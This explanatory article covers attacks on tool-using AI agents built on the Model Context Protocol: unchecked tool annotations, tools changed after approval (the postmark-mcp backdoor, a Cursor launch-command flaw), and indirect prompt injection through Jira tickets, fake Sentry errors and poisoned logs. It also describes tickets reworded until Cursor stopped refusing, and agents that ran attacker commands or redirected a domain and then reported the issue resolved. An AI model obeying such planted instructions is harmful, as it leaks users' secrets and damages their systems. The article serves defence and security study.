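An automatic check would help only partly. The researchers' scanner, which looks for suspicious wording in descriptions, caught 20 of their 45 scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they contained instructions to use a related tool instead. Since harmless descriptions also contain instructions, a user who reads the full text may also have trouble telling them from harmful ones.

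A related weakness of per-call confirmation, as Shaikh and Montaruli observe, is that it verifies the action but not where the idea for it came from. A confirmation prompt for `add_comment` can show the operator the text of the comment, but not that the description of `audit_page` led the model to write it.

### What a server's owner declares about a tool

A client that asks about only some calls needs a way to choose them. Tool definitions can include four optional annotations for this purpose:

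| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True for `query_metrics` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, not just add to it | True | True for `edit_alert_rule`, which replaces the old threshold |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | False for `create_ticket`, which would file a second ticket |
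| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | True | True for `audit_page` |

The defaults are deliberately cautious. Clients should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. But in a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol reported that many servers omit the annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

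The server's owner writes the annotations, and the protocol has no step that compares them with the tool's code. An owner can therefore mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, by mistake or on purpose. Even a correct annotation can lead a client to skip a prompt it should have shown. For example, if the owner of `audit_page` correctly marks it as read-only, a client that skips confirmation for all read-only tools would let the agent disclose an internal address without asking the operator.

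The protocol's developers argued about this before they adopted the annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an untrustworthy flag. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. They compromised on the specification's current rule, which lets a client rely on annotations only from a trusted server.

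The maintainers argue that hints are still useful. A company that runs its own tool servers can reasonably trust their annotations and use them to decide which calls need confirmation. A program that enforces company rules can combine hints with other information, for example to block open-world tools once the agent has read private data. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls and sandboxing, which work even if an annotation is false.

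None of this answers the objection for unknown servers. The maintainers concede that a client can't act on an untrusted read-only hint, because skipping a confirmation makes sense only if the hint is true. They also report that most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust and make no further distinction. Such a client might accept a malicious server's annotations as soon as the user connects it, letting the attacker avoid confirmation prompts with a false hint.

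A client could avoid this by letting untrusted hints add prompts but never remove them. It would still ask before running a tool wrongly marked as read-only, and an unnecessary warning about a tool wrongly marked as destructive would take the user only a few seconds to dismiss. The operator's client could then rely on the dashboard server's annotations, because her own company runs that server, and ask about every call to `audit_page` regardless of its annotations. She would have to look outside the approval prompt to check what the page-audit company had declared, since in March the maintainers knew of no client that showed annotations there.

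## How can a tool change after it has been approved?

The operator approved her tools in the first week, and her agent has used them ever since. This creates what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which someone changes a thing after a program checks it but before the program relies on the result. For example, a program confirms that a file is harmless, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. That gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, but months can pass between the operator's first approval of a tool and her agent's latest call to it.

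Security researchers call a harmful change made to a tool after approval a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, explains that clients can miss such a change because they often tie the user's approval to the tool's name and don't check the complete definition again before each call. If the name stays the same, nothing prompts such a client to ask the user for approval again.

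A tool can change in five ways:

| Change | Who can make it | Can the client detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rewritten definition | The server's owner, or anyone else who can alter the server | Yes, if it kept the approved definition and compares the full text |
| A newly added tool | The server's owner or an intruder, or an administrator who widens the user's rights | Yes, because the name is new |
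| New code behind an unchanged definition | The server's owner, or anyone else who can alter the server | Not if the server is remote. On the user's own machine, only by inspecting the program's files |
| An updated package or dependency | The publisher of the package or of any package it relies on, or someone who takes over a publisher's account | Not from the tool list, unless the definition changes too |
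| A changed launch command | Anyone who can edit the client's configuration, such as a colleague who works on the same project | Yes, because the client reads the command before running it |

The last column is based on what the client handles. The client receives definitions and results from the server and reads its own configuration, but the server never sends it code.

### How a new definition reaches the model

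A changed definition takes effect when the client next fetches the tool list. The specification's example freshness time is 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes), and a day has 86,400,000:

86,400,000 ÷ 300,000 = 288

If the tool list expires every five minutes, a client that refreshes it each time fetches it 288 times a day, or 8,640 times in 30 days. The operator approved one version on day 1, but any later fetch could return a different one, and the client isn't required to get her approval again.

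The figure of 288 is for an agent in constant use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a client should fetch an expired list again only when it next needs the list, not in the background. An agent used for eight hours therefore fetches the list at most 96 times, and one left closed over the weekend doesn't fetch it at all. Other servers may cause more fetches. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the default freshness time in the official Python SDK is zero, which allows a client to fetch the list every time it needs it.

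With a long tool list, it may be unclear which version the user approved. A server can split the list into pages, each with its own freshness time, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that the pages come from the same version. A client could hold one page from before a change and another from after it, unless it fetches the whole list again.

If the client has subscribed to change announcements, the server should also send it a list-changed notification. In the specification's example, this message contains only the method name `notifications/tools/list_changed`, without identifying which tool changed or how. The client then treats its stored list as out of date, even if the five minutes aren't over, and sends a new `tools/list` request. The diagram of this exchange in Model Context Protocol ends when the server returns the updated tools and has no step in which the client asks the user for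 consent.

The notification can even make the change harder to review. The official Python SDK removes the stored list before the developer's code receives the notification, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A developer who wants to show users what changed must therefore keep a separate copy of the old list.

Both mechanisms exist to keep the client's list accurate. When a server's owner corrects a mistake or withdraws a dangerous tool, the correction reaches the model quickly, but a harmful change does so just as quickly. An attacker doesn't need the notification, since the client will pick up the new definition at the next refresh.

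McCaffrey (2026) introduced freshness times in the proposal *TTL for List Results* and considered the risk that a malicious server could set a very long one so that clients keep outdated data. McCaffrey judged this risk minimal because clients can ignore the freshness time. That is reasonable for outdated data, but a rug pull relies on up-to-date data that nobody has checked.

### A rewritten definition

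Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a rewritten tool definition leads to the theft of financial records. A finance team builds an agent that answers questions about suppliers' invoices. The team connects it to the company's supplier database and email, and to an outside company's server that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

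A developer then publishes an update to that server. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, but the description now contains an instruction, disguised as part of a fraud check, for the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its request. If the set-up doesn't require new approval when a description changes, the instruction takes effect without review.

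When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent reads the invoices with the analyst's permissions and sends a summary of them to the outside server. The server passes the summary to the attacker and returns a plausible answer about the bank details, which is all the analyst sees.

The client could have detected this change because the new description passed through it, but only by comparing the complete text, since the name and summary had not changed. Checks on the individual steps would probably have found nothing wrong, because the company had approved the tool, the analyst was allowed to read the invoices, and the outside server was on the list of permitted destinations.

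Microsoft recommends reviewing a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. In most companies, though, the team that built the agent controls only the system prompt, and the tool description belongs to another company that can change it without asking.

The scenario is an illustration, not a report of a theft. Microsoft says it reflects techniques seen in 2026 against a growing range of companies' agents, but gives no number and names no affected organisation. The Hacker News (2026) also describes it as an example of the pattern rather than a report on a named victim. Microsoft doesn't report how often an agent would follow the planted instruction. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned definitions suggest that this would depend heavily on the model.

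### A fourth tool on day 30

Suppose the operator's page-audit server had offered three tools instead of one when she connected it: `audit_page`, `list_audits` for finding earlier results, and `compare_audits` for comparing two of them. She approved all three on day 1. On day 30, the outside company adds `share_audit`, which publishes a result at an address that anyone can open. The company means no harm and added the tool because its customers wanted an easy way to send results to their web designers.

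That morning, the operator's client fetches the list and passes all four tool definitions to the model with her next question. Hidden instructions in the description of `share_audit` could therefore redirect her other tools, as in the shadowing attack, before she knows that the new tool exists.

The approval that the operator's client recorded on day 1 determines whether she sees a prompt when the agent first calls `share_audit`. If the client saved the names of three tools, it has no approval for this fourth one and asks her. If she used a setting like GitLab's, which approves a server's current and future tools, the call goes ahead without a prompt. The agent could then publish the audit of an internal page, although she never decided to let it publish anything.

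A client that keeps the list of tools the user originally approved could easily flag a new tool as soon as it appears, because its name isn't on that list. If the client instead overwrites the list at each refresh, it can compare the current list only with the previous one, so a tool that appeared while the user was on holiday may no longer look new when she returns.

### New code behind the same definition

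A tool's definition describes what it is supposed to do, but the server's code determines what it actually does. The page-audit company could change the code behind `audit_page` between two calls, for example to keep a copy of every address it receives. The definition, arguments and results would all look the same to the operator's client.

A user can inspect the code of a tool server that runs on their own machine. But the server often comes as a package from a public registry, and the publisher can release a new version at any time. The package usually relies on other packages, whose publishers can do the same. If the launch command doesn't specify the package's version, it may start a newer release the next time it runs.

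An update to the postmark-mcp package allowed it to steal emails in September 2025. Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing a tool server on GitHub but hadn't released it on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Someone else copied the code and published it there as postmark-mcp. Koi, a security company, discovered that from version 1.0.16 on, the package secretly sent its developer a blind copy of emails. Koi called it the first sighting of a malicious MCP server in the real world. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that the company had no part in it.

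The package's code changed while its definition stayed the same. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares the harmless version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and finds only one notable difference, the line that adds the hidden recipient. Koi also found that nothing else had changed in version 1.0.16. The added line is in the code that carries out the call. The email tool's definition lists eight arguments, including the recipient, the subject and the text, but none for a blind copy.

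Koi wrote that the package copied every email. In the code that Snyk reproduced, however, only `sendEmail` adds the hidden recipient, and a second tool that sends emails based on templates doesn't.

Nothing that passed through the client would have revealed the theft. A confirmation prompt would have shown the correct arguments, because the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call. The result showed success and listed only the intended recipient. In release 1.0.18, the server still sent clients the version number 1.0.0. The copied files also named as their author someone who writes about the genuine server on Postmark's blog.

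A client that compared each new definition with the approved one would therefore have missed the change, and so would a scanner that searches definitions for hidden instructions. Snyk recommends its own scanner of this kind but acknowledges that the attack used a backdoor in the code. It also advised companies to block the attacker's domain on their networks, but that would probably not have stopped the copies, because the server sent each email to Postmark as usual and Postmark's machines delivered it to both the intended recipient and the attacker.

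Comparing each release's code with that of the previous release would have exposed the added line. Koi reports that its software flagged version 1.0.16 for a change in behaviour, although this is a vendor's account of its own product. A company could also have found the hidden recipient in its email logs, but only after the first copy had been sent.

The postmark-mcp package was harmless for about two days, so staying on an old version would have protected fewer people than Koi's and Postmark's accounts suggest. Both describe fifteen harmless versions that built up trust, and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. But Snyk's timeline dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September.

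The package was gone from npm by 25 September. Anyone who first installed it in the week before that probably got the backdoor immediately and approved a tool that was already stealing email. Those users' mistake was trusting an impostor, not missing a later change. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack.

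The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) counted 1,643 downloads in total, so the weekly figure accounts for almost all of them. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one company can download a package many times and automated systems download packages that nobody runs. The theft may have continued after the package's removal from npm, which doesn't delete installed copies.

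### A changed launch command

A client starts a local tool server by running a command from its configuration. Anyone who can edit that command can make the client run a different program, even one that isn't a tool server.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, showed in *CVE-2025-54136* how an attacker could use this against Cursor users. As in Claude Code, a project's files can include a list of tool servers. Cursor's list gives each server's name, launch command and arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first found it, but it tied the approval to the entry's name and didn't check whether the command had changed since.

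An attacker with write access to a shared project could therefore add an entry with a harmless command, wait until a colleague approved it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command without asking every time the colleague opened the project. The researchers demonstrated the attack by gaining remote control of a victim's machine. It didn't require the model to make a mistake or even to call a tool.

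INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and earlier as vulnerable. It adds that an attacker who could already edit files on the victim's machine could make the same change. Such an attacker gains less from it, because they can often do harm in other ways. The greater danger was in shared projects, where one person's edit reaches everyone else's machine through ordinary collaboration.

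This was a demonstration, and according to Tenable, a security company, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure. Check Point's researchers reported it on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt.

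The fix was possible because Cursor reads the command from a file on the user's machine immediately before running it, so it only has to compare the current entry with the approved one. But the comparison doesn't cover the program that the command starts. An entry that launched postmark-mcp without specifying a version would have been identical before and after the backdoor was added, so it wouldn't have triggered a new approval request.

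### Why honest developers change their tools

Most working software changes regularly, so a client that treated every change as an attack would often be wrong. Postmark's genuine tool server, for example, grew from four tools to 24 in about a year, according to the company, with new ones for tasks such as searching messages and finding out why an email didn't arrive. Postmark also added annotations to all 24 so that clients can warn users before an agent deletes something or sends a real email. These annotations changed the definitions of existing tools.

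The genuine server changed its tool definitions far more than the fake one. A client that asked for consent again whenever a definition changed would have interrupted users for Postmark's legitimate updates without alerting them to the theft.

Some changes make a tool safer to approve. In May 2026, Customer.io, which sells software for marketing messages, replaced its single general tool, `cio_api`, with separate tools for reading, writing and deleting, according to its guide *Update your MCP client*. A user can now let the agent read without approval prompts and still confirm every deletion. A client that checks only for differences would detect this change as one missing tool and three unknown ones.

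Other changes have technical reasons. Craft CMS's *Version 2.0.1* describes a plugin update that added the prefix `stimmt_` to the name of every tool in the plugin. The tool server in Craft, a system for managing websites, won't start if two tools have the same name, and the plugin's developers wanted to prevent a future clash. If a client stores approvals by name, its user has to approve all of the plugin's tools again, even though they may work exactly as before.

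Code also changes for good reasons while a tool's purpose stays the same. In version 2.0.0 of its server, Postmark replaced the library its tools used to contact its email service, partly so that it could identify requests from agents in its logs. Security fixes are a more urgent reason. An administrator who had refused every update to Grafana Labs' tool server would still be running the version that Pillar Security's researchers exploited. Keeping the approved version protects a user from backdoors added later, but it also preserves any flaws the version already had.

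### How common harmful changes are

The three disclosures describe one real theft, one demonstrated flaw and one scenario. They show that harmful changes are possible and that at least one has happened, but not how often they happen. Measuring that would require following many tools over time, recording every change and determining which ones were harmful. Microsoft's remark about a growing range of affected agents suggests that the company has seen more cases than it describes, but it gives no count.

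Lists of known threats don't show how often rug pulls happen, either. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes rug pulls among 38 threats to systems that use the protocol. It lists a threat only if there is documented evidence that someone has carried it out successfully, but a laboratory test is sufficient.

Counting malicious packages would overstate how often tools change after approval, because some packages are harmful from the start. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)*, an entry in a public database of software security problems, describes a 2026 package that imitated a tool server for PostgreSQL databases. It sent the computer's name and other details to an outside address during installation, without needing anyone to approve a tool.

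There are probably more cases than researchers have discovered. Snyk could show what had changed in postmark-mcp because npm distributed the code of both versions publicly. The page-audit company's code runs on its own machines, so outside researchers can't compare versions. If the company or an intruder made a harmful change to that code without changing the definitions, the operator might learn of it only from its effects.

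## How can a ticket or an error report redirect an agent whose tools have not changed?

Tool poisoning and rug pulls usually require control over a tool server. An attacker without that control can instead put instructions to the model in data that the agent will read, such as a ticket, a web page or an error report. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The tool still does what the user approved. For example, `read_ticket` returns the text of a ticket, but that text contains the attacker's instructions.

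Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model receives tool results, tool definitions and the user's question as one sequence of text, and can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can label tool results and train models to ignore instructions in them, which makes the attack fail more often but doesn't rule it out.

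Grafana Labs' tool server failed to check who was calling it. That check doesn't help when a ticket or error report redirects an agent, because the harmful calls come from the user's own agent through her own client.

### Why outsiders can write to operations data

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* as the first security analysis of agents that diagnose and repair IT systems. These agents rely on telemetry: logs (records of single events), metrics (measurements over time) and traces (records of a request's path through services). Pasquini and colleagues say earlier work on these agents assumed that telemetry was trustworthy.

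Outsiders can influence telemetry because a well-designed application records what caused an error. If a login fails, the log may contain the username that the visitor typed. If a page doesn't exist, the log may contain the address they requested. Anyone who wants to put text in the log can therefore make a request that fails. Other operations data is open to outsiders for equally good reasons:

| Data | How an outsider's text gets in | Why the system accepts it |
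|---|---|---|
| Support ticket | They fill in a form or send an email | Customers need a way to report problems |
| Error event | They send a false report with a key copied from the website's code | Visitors' browsers need to report real errors |
| Log entry | They make a request that fails | Staff need to see what caused the failure |
| Alert | They cause enough errors to trigger a real alert, or use a public key to plant a false one | Staff need to learn about problems quickly |

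The agent reads tickets and error reports with an insider's permissions. A customer of the web shop can see only their own tickets, while the operator's agent can read the whole queue and query the monitoring system. If the agent follows instructions in a customer's ticket, the customer can use that access through the agent.

The attacker can also influence when the agent reads the text. Some companies have an agent start work automatically when an alert goes off, and an attacker may be able to trigger an alert just by sending a burst of requests that fail.

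### A ticket in Jira Service Management

Atlassian's Jira Service Management lets people outside a company file tickets through a web portal for the company's staff to handle. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes how researchers at Cato Networks, a network security company, used this service to demonstrate indirect prompt injection through Atlassian's tool server.

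An attacker who never contacted Atlassian's tool server filed a ticket as an outside user. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI model connected to that server. The model followed the instructions in the ticket with the engineer's permissions, retrieved internal data that the attacker had no right to see, and wrote it into the same ticket.

The data left through the ticket, so the attacker didn't need their own machine to receive it. A company that monitors its network for connections to unknown addresses probably wouldn't have noticed, because the agent communicated only with Atlassian.

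Waizel and colleagues also describe a slower attack, which they didn't test. An attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a request with hidden instructions that make the agent comment on every open ticket. The agent only has to post the comment, which links to a fake internal page. An employee who opens the link the next day gets malware on their computer.

The demonstration shows that this route can work, but the researchers give no success rate, don't say whether the engineer's client asked for confirmation, and report no reply from Atlassian. They say the problem isn't specific to one vendor. Atlassian warns customers who use MCP clients that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

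Cato sells software that can block tool calls or raise an alert about them, and Cato suggests a rule for calls that create, add or edit something. If the operator's company blocked such calls, her agent couldn't post internal figures in a comment, but it also couldn't file tickets, which is one of the reasons she connected it.

### An email that becomes a Jira ticket

An outsider may be able to create a ticket without access to the ticket system. Many companies link Jira to Zendesk, a customer-support service, so that an email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira ticket. A developer who opens the ticket in Jira may not realise that a stranger wrote it.

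Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes two tests of this route with Cursor. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the "Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click" vulnerability?* (2025), Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published the findings on 1 August 2025. The agent in her tests could use Jira through a tool server, read files on the developer's machine and send web requests, so a ticket could lead to the theft of data that had never been in Jira.

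In the first test, Simakov asked Cursor for help with a ticket that requested secrets from the project's files. Cursor refused on security grounds. After she reworded the ticket, Cursor found a login token and sent it out. It could do this through either a web request to the attacker's address or a ticket comment, which would reach the attacker if the company also sent Jira comments back to Zendesk.

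For the second test, Simakov stored dummy cloud credentials outside the project. Cursor had a setting for protecting external files, but it didn't prevent the agent from reading them. The agent rejected several versions of the ticket before one succeeded. The agent then prepared to send the credentials out, but she had switched off auto-run as a precaution, so the call waited for approval.

Auto-run lets Cursor's agent make tool calls without asking for approval each time, and the attack can finish unattended only if auto-run is on. Zenity Labs considers this a common configuration because approving every call is exhausting. Other clients have moved in the same direction. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which asks for approval less often, on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. Zenity Labs calls its attack "0click", but the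 developer still has to ask the agent to deal with the ticket.

Simakov reported the issue on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that it was a known issue. They recommended that users review each tool server before installing it and choose only those that access trusted content. This advice is hard to follow for a ticket system, because a review of the Jira server would have found nothing wrong, and a queue that customers write to can't contain only trusted content.

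Zenity Labs gives no success rate either. The model's refusals offered some protection, but an attacker can send another email after each one, and the developer may see only a few odd tickets.

### A false error report in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. The code of a website that uses Sentry contains a public key that lets visitors' browsers send these reports. No one can read data with the key, so Sentry describes it as safe to publish. In June 2026, Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, disclosed how an attacker can use such a key to run code on a developer's machine.

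Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes one such attack. An attacker copies a Sentry key and uses it to send Sentry a false error event. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent retrieves the event through Sentry's tool server. The event contains what looks like Sentry's advice on resolving the error, including a command. The agent runs the command with the developer's privileges, and the attacker's code can then send cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets to the attacker's server.

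Sentry's tool server only had to return the error report. The agent did the damage through its command-line access, so making the Sentry server read-only wouldn't have prevented it.

The server also made the false advice more convincing. It returned the attacker's formatted text in a form that looked identical to Sentry's own template, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. They may have done so partly because they mistook the text for Sentry's advice and therefore did not treat it as untrusted.

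Tenet Security found 2,388 organisations with keys that accepted false events. An attacker could plant text at any of them, but an organisation is at risk only if someone there also lets an agent read Sentry and run commands. Tenet also says that more than 100 agents acted on its events. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, these included assistants that ran the researchers' test code at more than 100 companies, so the attack worked outside the laboratory.

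The most widely quoted success rate is 85%. The Next Web attributes it to controlled tests, and Infosecurity Magazine to tests across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Neither gives the number of attempts or separate results for each agent, so the rate is good evidence that the attack often worked, but not that any particular agent would fail 85% of the time.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". Instead, it added a filter that blocks one specific string, and an attacker can avoid it by changing the wording. Sentry's broader point is reasonable, though, because a service that accepts reports from any browser can't easily distinguish false errors from real ones. Its tool server could at least mark which text came from the person who sent the report, but Tenet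 found that agents ran the code despite a general warning, which suggests that labels alone wouldn't be enough.

### How manipulated telemetry misleads repair agents

The Jira and Sentry disclosures show that these routes work but reveal little about what makes an attack succeed or fail. Pasquini and colleagues studied this more systematically, using agents that investigate incidents and propose or carry out repairs. The attacker in their experiments knew nothing about the system's internals and had only an ordinary visitor's access.

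In one example, the researchers attacked a test version of a social network. Their program sent 120 requests, many of them faulty, and these produced 29 telemetry entries containing the attacker's text. The errors also triggered an alert, which started the agent. It checked several metrics, then opened the web server's logs in its fifth step. There it found and adopted a false explanation of the errors and a suggested repair, which was to install software from a source the attacker controlled.

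The full experiment used three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, and the researchers ran each combination five times:

3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 180 trials

They counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposed or executed repair matched the attacker's goal. A separate model compared the two, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 of its verdicts by hand. Each rate in the table is an average over all the trials with that setting:

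| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Application** | |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel reservations | 82% |
| **Agent design** | |
| ReAct | 91% |
| Flash, which adds supervision of the agent's steps | 89% |
| **Model** | |
| GPT-4o | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| **Harmful repair** | |
| Add the attacker's software source | 88% |
| Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| Return to a software version with a known flaw | 93% |

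The overall rate was 90%, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 20 failed trials, which would make it 89%. The hotel application was the hardest to attack because an outsider could insert text only as part of a web address, and URL encoding distorted the text, so the agents often ignored it. GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to detect that the planted text didn't belong in a log, but even with the Flash design, 82% of the attacks on it succeeded.

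The wording of the planted text mattered far more than the model. The researchers repeated the attack with ten standard prompt injections, which openly try to replace the agent's task with another. No attempt succeeded, even against the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of the attempts. The attacks that had succeeded left the agent's task in place and offered a plausible way to complete it.

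So a company's agent can reject every well-known injection in testing and still be vulnerable. Three prompt injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta, also failed to catch the attacks reliably. Advice to restart a server or install an older version is normal in operations work, so a detector that looks for suspicious commands will find little to flag.

A person reviewing the agent's proposal may also miss the problem, because the agents often added accurate details that the attacker's text had not contained, such as the exact version of the web server. These details made the false diagnosis look like the result of a real investigation.

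### What a defence can remove

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. During setup, the software sends harmless marker text to the application the way an attacker would, records where it turns up in the telemetry, and creates templates for those entries. When the agent later requests a log, the software replaces each outsider-controlled value with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. Human staff can still read the original log.

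When the researchers repeated their experiments with AIOpsShield, it stopped every attack and the agents still did their normal work about as well. The result applies to attacks through telemetry fields that the setup had found. The software can miss a field that nobody tested or a log entry without a regular structure. It also can't stop a malicious tool from giving the agent instructions by another route.

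The defence works only if the agent can find a fault largely without text written by outsiders. It usually can with a failed login, where it needs to know that the login failed but not what name someone typed. The operator's company could use this approach for logs on its dashboard server, but replacing customers' words with labels would make `read_ticket` useless, because the agent reads a ticket for those words. `audit_page` has the same problem because it has to examine text from the page.

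### Tests with Claude Code in 2026

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, so the 90% rate is weak evidence about current ones. Newer evidence comes from further attacks that Tenet presented at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, one of them started with a request blocked by Cloudflare, whose services include protecting websites and managing their domain settings. Cloudflare's firewall logged the request word for word, including the attacker's instructions. When an analyst asked an agent to review the event, the agent changed the targeted company's domain settings to point to the attacker's domain and reported the issue as resolved.

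Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. If that means ten attempts, the true rate could be from about 60% to 98%. SecurityWeek doesn't name the model version, and Tenet has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the test suggests that newer agents can follow instructions planted in logs, even though some recent models resisted nearly all the poisoned tool definitions in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two results aren't directly comparable, since a model may treat a log entry differently from a tool description.

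In a second attack, the researchers used a public key for Datadog, a monitoring service, to plant a false urgent alert. An engineer's agent read the alert and ran the attacker's command. In a third attack, Sentry's own agent, Seer, took a false fix from an error report and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the code. The coding agent had no indication that the fix came from an outsider.

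Tenet also used one AI agent to develop attack text against another, and the attacking agent used each refusal to improve its next attempt. This was a laboratory test, but it suggests that testing a model against a fixed set of attacks may overstate how well it resists an attacker who keeps trying.

### The lethal trifecta

Whether an attacker can steal data through an agent depends on what the agent's tools can do together. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data to an attacker. He calls the Atlassian and Cursor demonstrations classic examples. The Sentry attack also fits, with the developer's secrets as the private data, the error event as the untrusted content, and the command line as the means of sending the secrets out.

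The operator's six tools provide all three:

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_metrics` | Internal sales and error figures | Only if a metric's labels contain visitors' input | No |
| `edit_alert_rule` | No | No | No |
| `audit_page` | No | Text from the page and the outside company's results | The address it sends |
| `read_ticket` | Customers' details and colleagues' notes | Text from customers | No |
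| `create_ticket` | No | No | Only if customers can see the new ticket |
| `add_comment` | No | No | Comments that customers can read |

Suppose an outsider files a complaint about the checkout and includes instructions for the operator's agent. The next morning, the operator asks whether last night's errors need a ticket. Her agent searches the queue with `read_ticket` and finds the complaint. If it follows the instructions, it retrieves sales figures with `query_metrics` and uses `add_comment` to post them in a reply to the complaint, where the outsider reads them.

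Both servers in this example belong to the operator's company, and neither has changed since she approved it. Disconnecting the page-audit server wouldn't help, because the ticket server has the whole trifecta on its own. The agent could copy one customer's details from the queue into a comment that another customer reads. Willison gives a similar example from GitHub's tool server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, access private code, and publish changes that reveal that code.

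When researchers find this combination in a finished product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data could leave. Vendors can't do this when users combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages. The page-audit company doesn't know that its tool shares an agent with the operator's sales figures, and her own company's developers may not know she connected the page-audit server. Willison concludes that users have to avoid the combination themselves. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three parts is missing.

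Willison is also suspicious of products that claim to detect, say, 95% of attacks. The arithmetic supports him. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the detector and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An attacker who can file 20 tickets would therefore get at least one past the detector about two-thirds of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a detector that catches one may also catch similar ones, but an attacker can change the wording after each failure. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the first 19 tickets.

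### Damage without sending data out

An attacker could use `edit_alert_rule` to do serious damage. The operator would miss this risk if she checked only for the lethal trifecta, because the table of her tools lists it as having none of the three properties.

Suppose a criminal wants to test stolen card numbers in the web shop's checkout, which will cause many failed payments. They first file a ticket blaming the expected errors on maintenance at a payment company and recommending a higher alert threshold until the maintenance ends. The agent reads the ticket while investigating the first errors and raises the threshold, so the team gets no alert during the attack. No private data leaves the company, and the criminal doesn't need a reply.

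The repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments worked similarly. When an agent returns a program to a version with a known flaw, the attacker can break in from outside without the agent sending them anything. In Tenet's Cloudflare test, the agent only had to change a setting to redirect the company's domain.

Willison defined the trifecta as a test for data theft, and it works well for that. This other kind of damage requires only untrusted content and a tool that can change something important. SecurityWeek quotes Tenet's version of this rule, in which an agent reads outside data that it trusts and can also act on it. The rule covers more attacks than the trifecta, but it also applies to almost every agent that does useful operations work. The operator could remove `add_comment` and still ask about errors and change alert rules. To satisfy the stricter rule, she would have to stop her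 agent either from reading customers' tickets or from changing anything.

Even an agent that can only read may cause harm if someone acts on its advice. If the operator took away `edit_alert_rule`, the agent could still tell her that the errors came from maintenance and that a higher threshold would stop the unnecessary alerts. It might support this with accurate error rates from the dashboard. She could then raise the threshold from her own account, and the monitoring system's log would show an ordinary change by an authorized employee.

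## Can recording a fingerprint of the approved tools close the gap?

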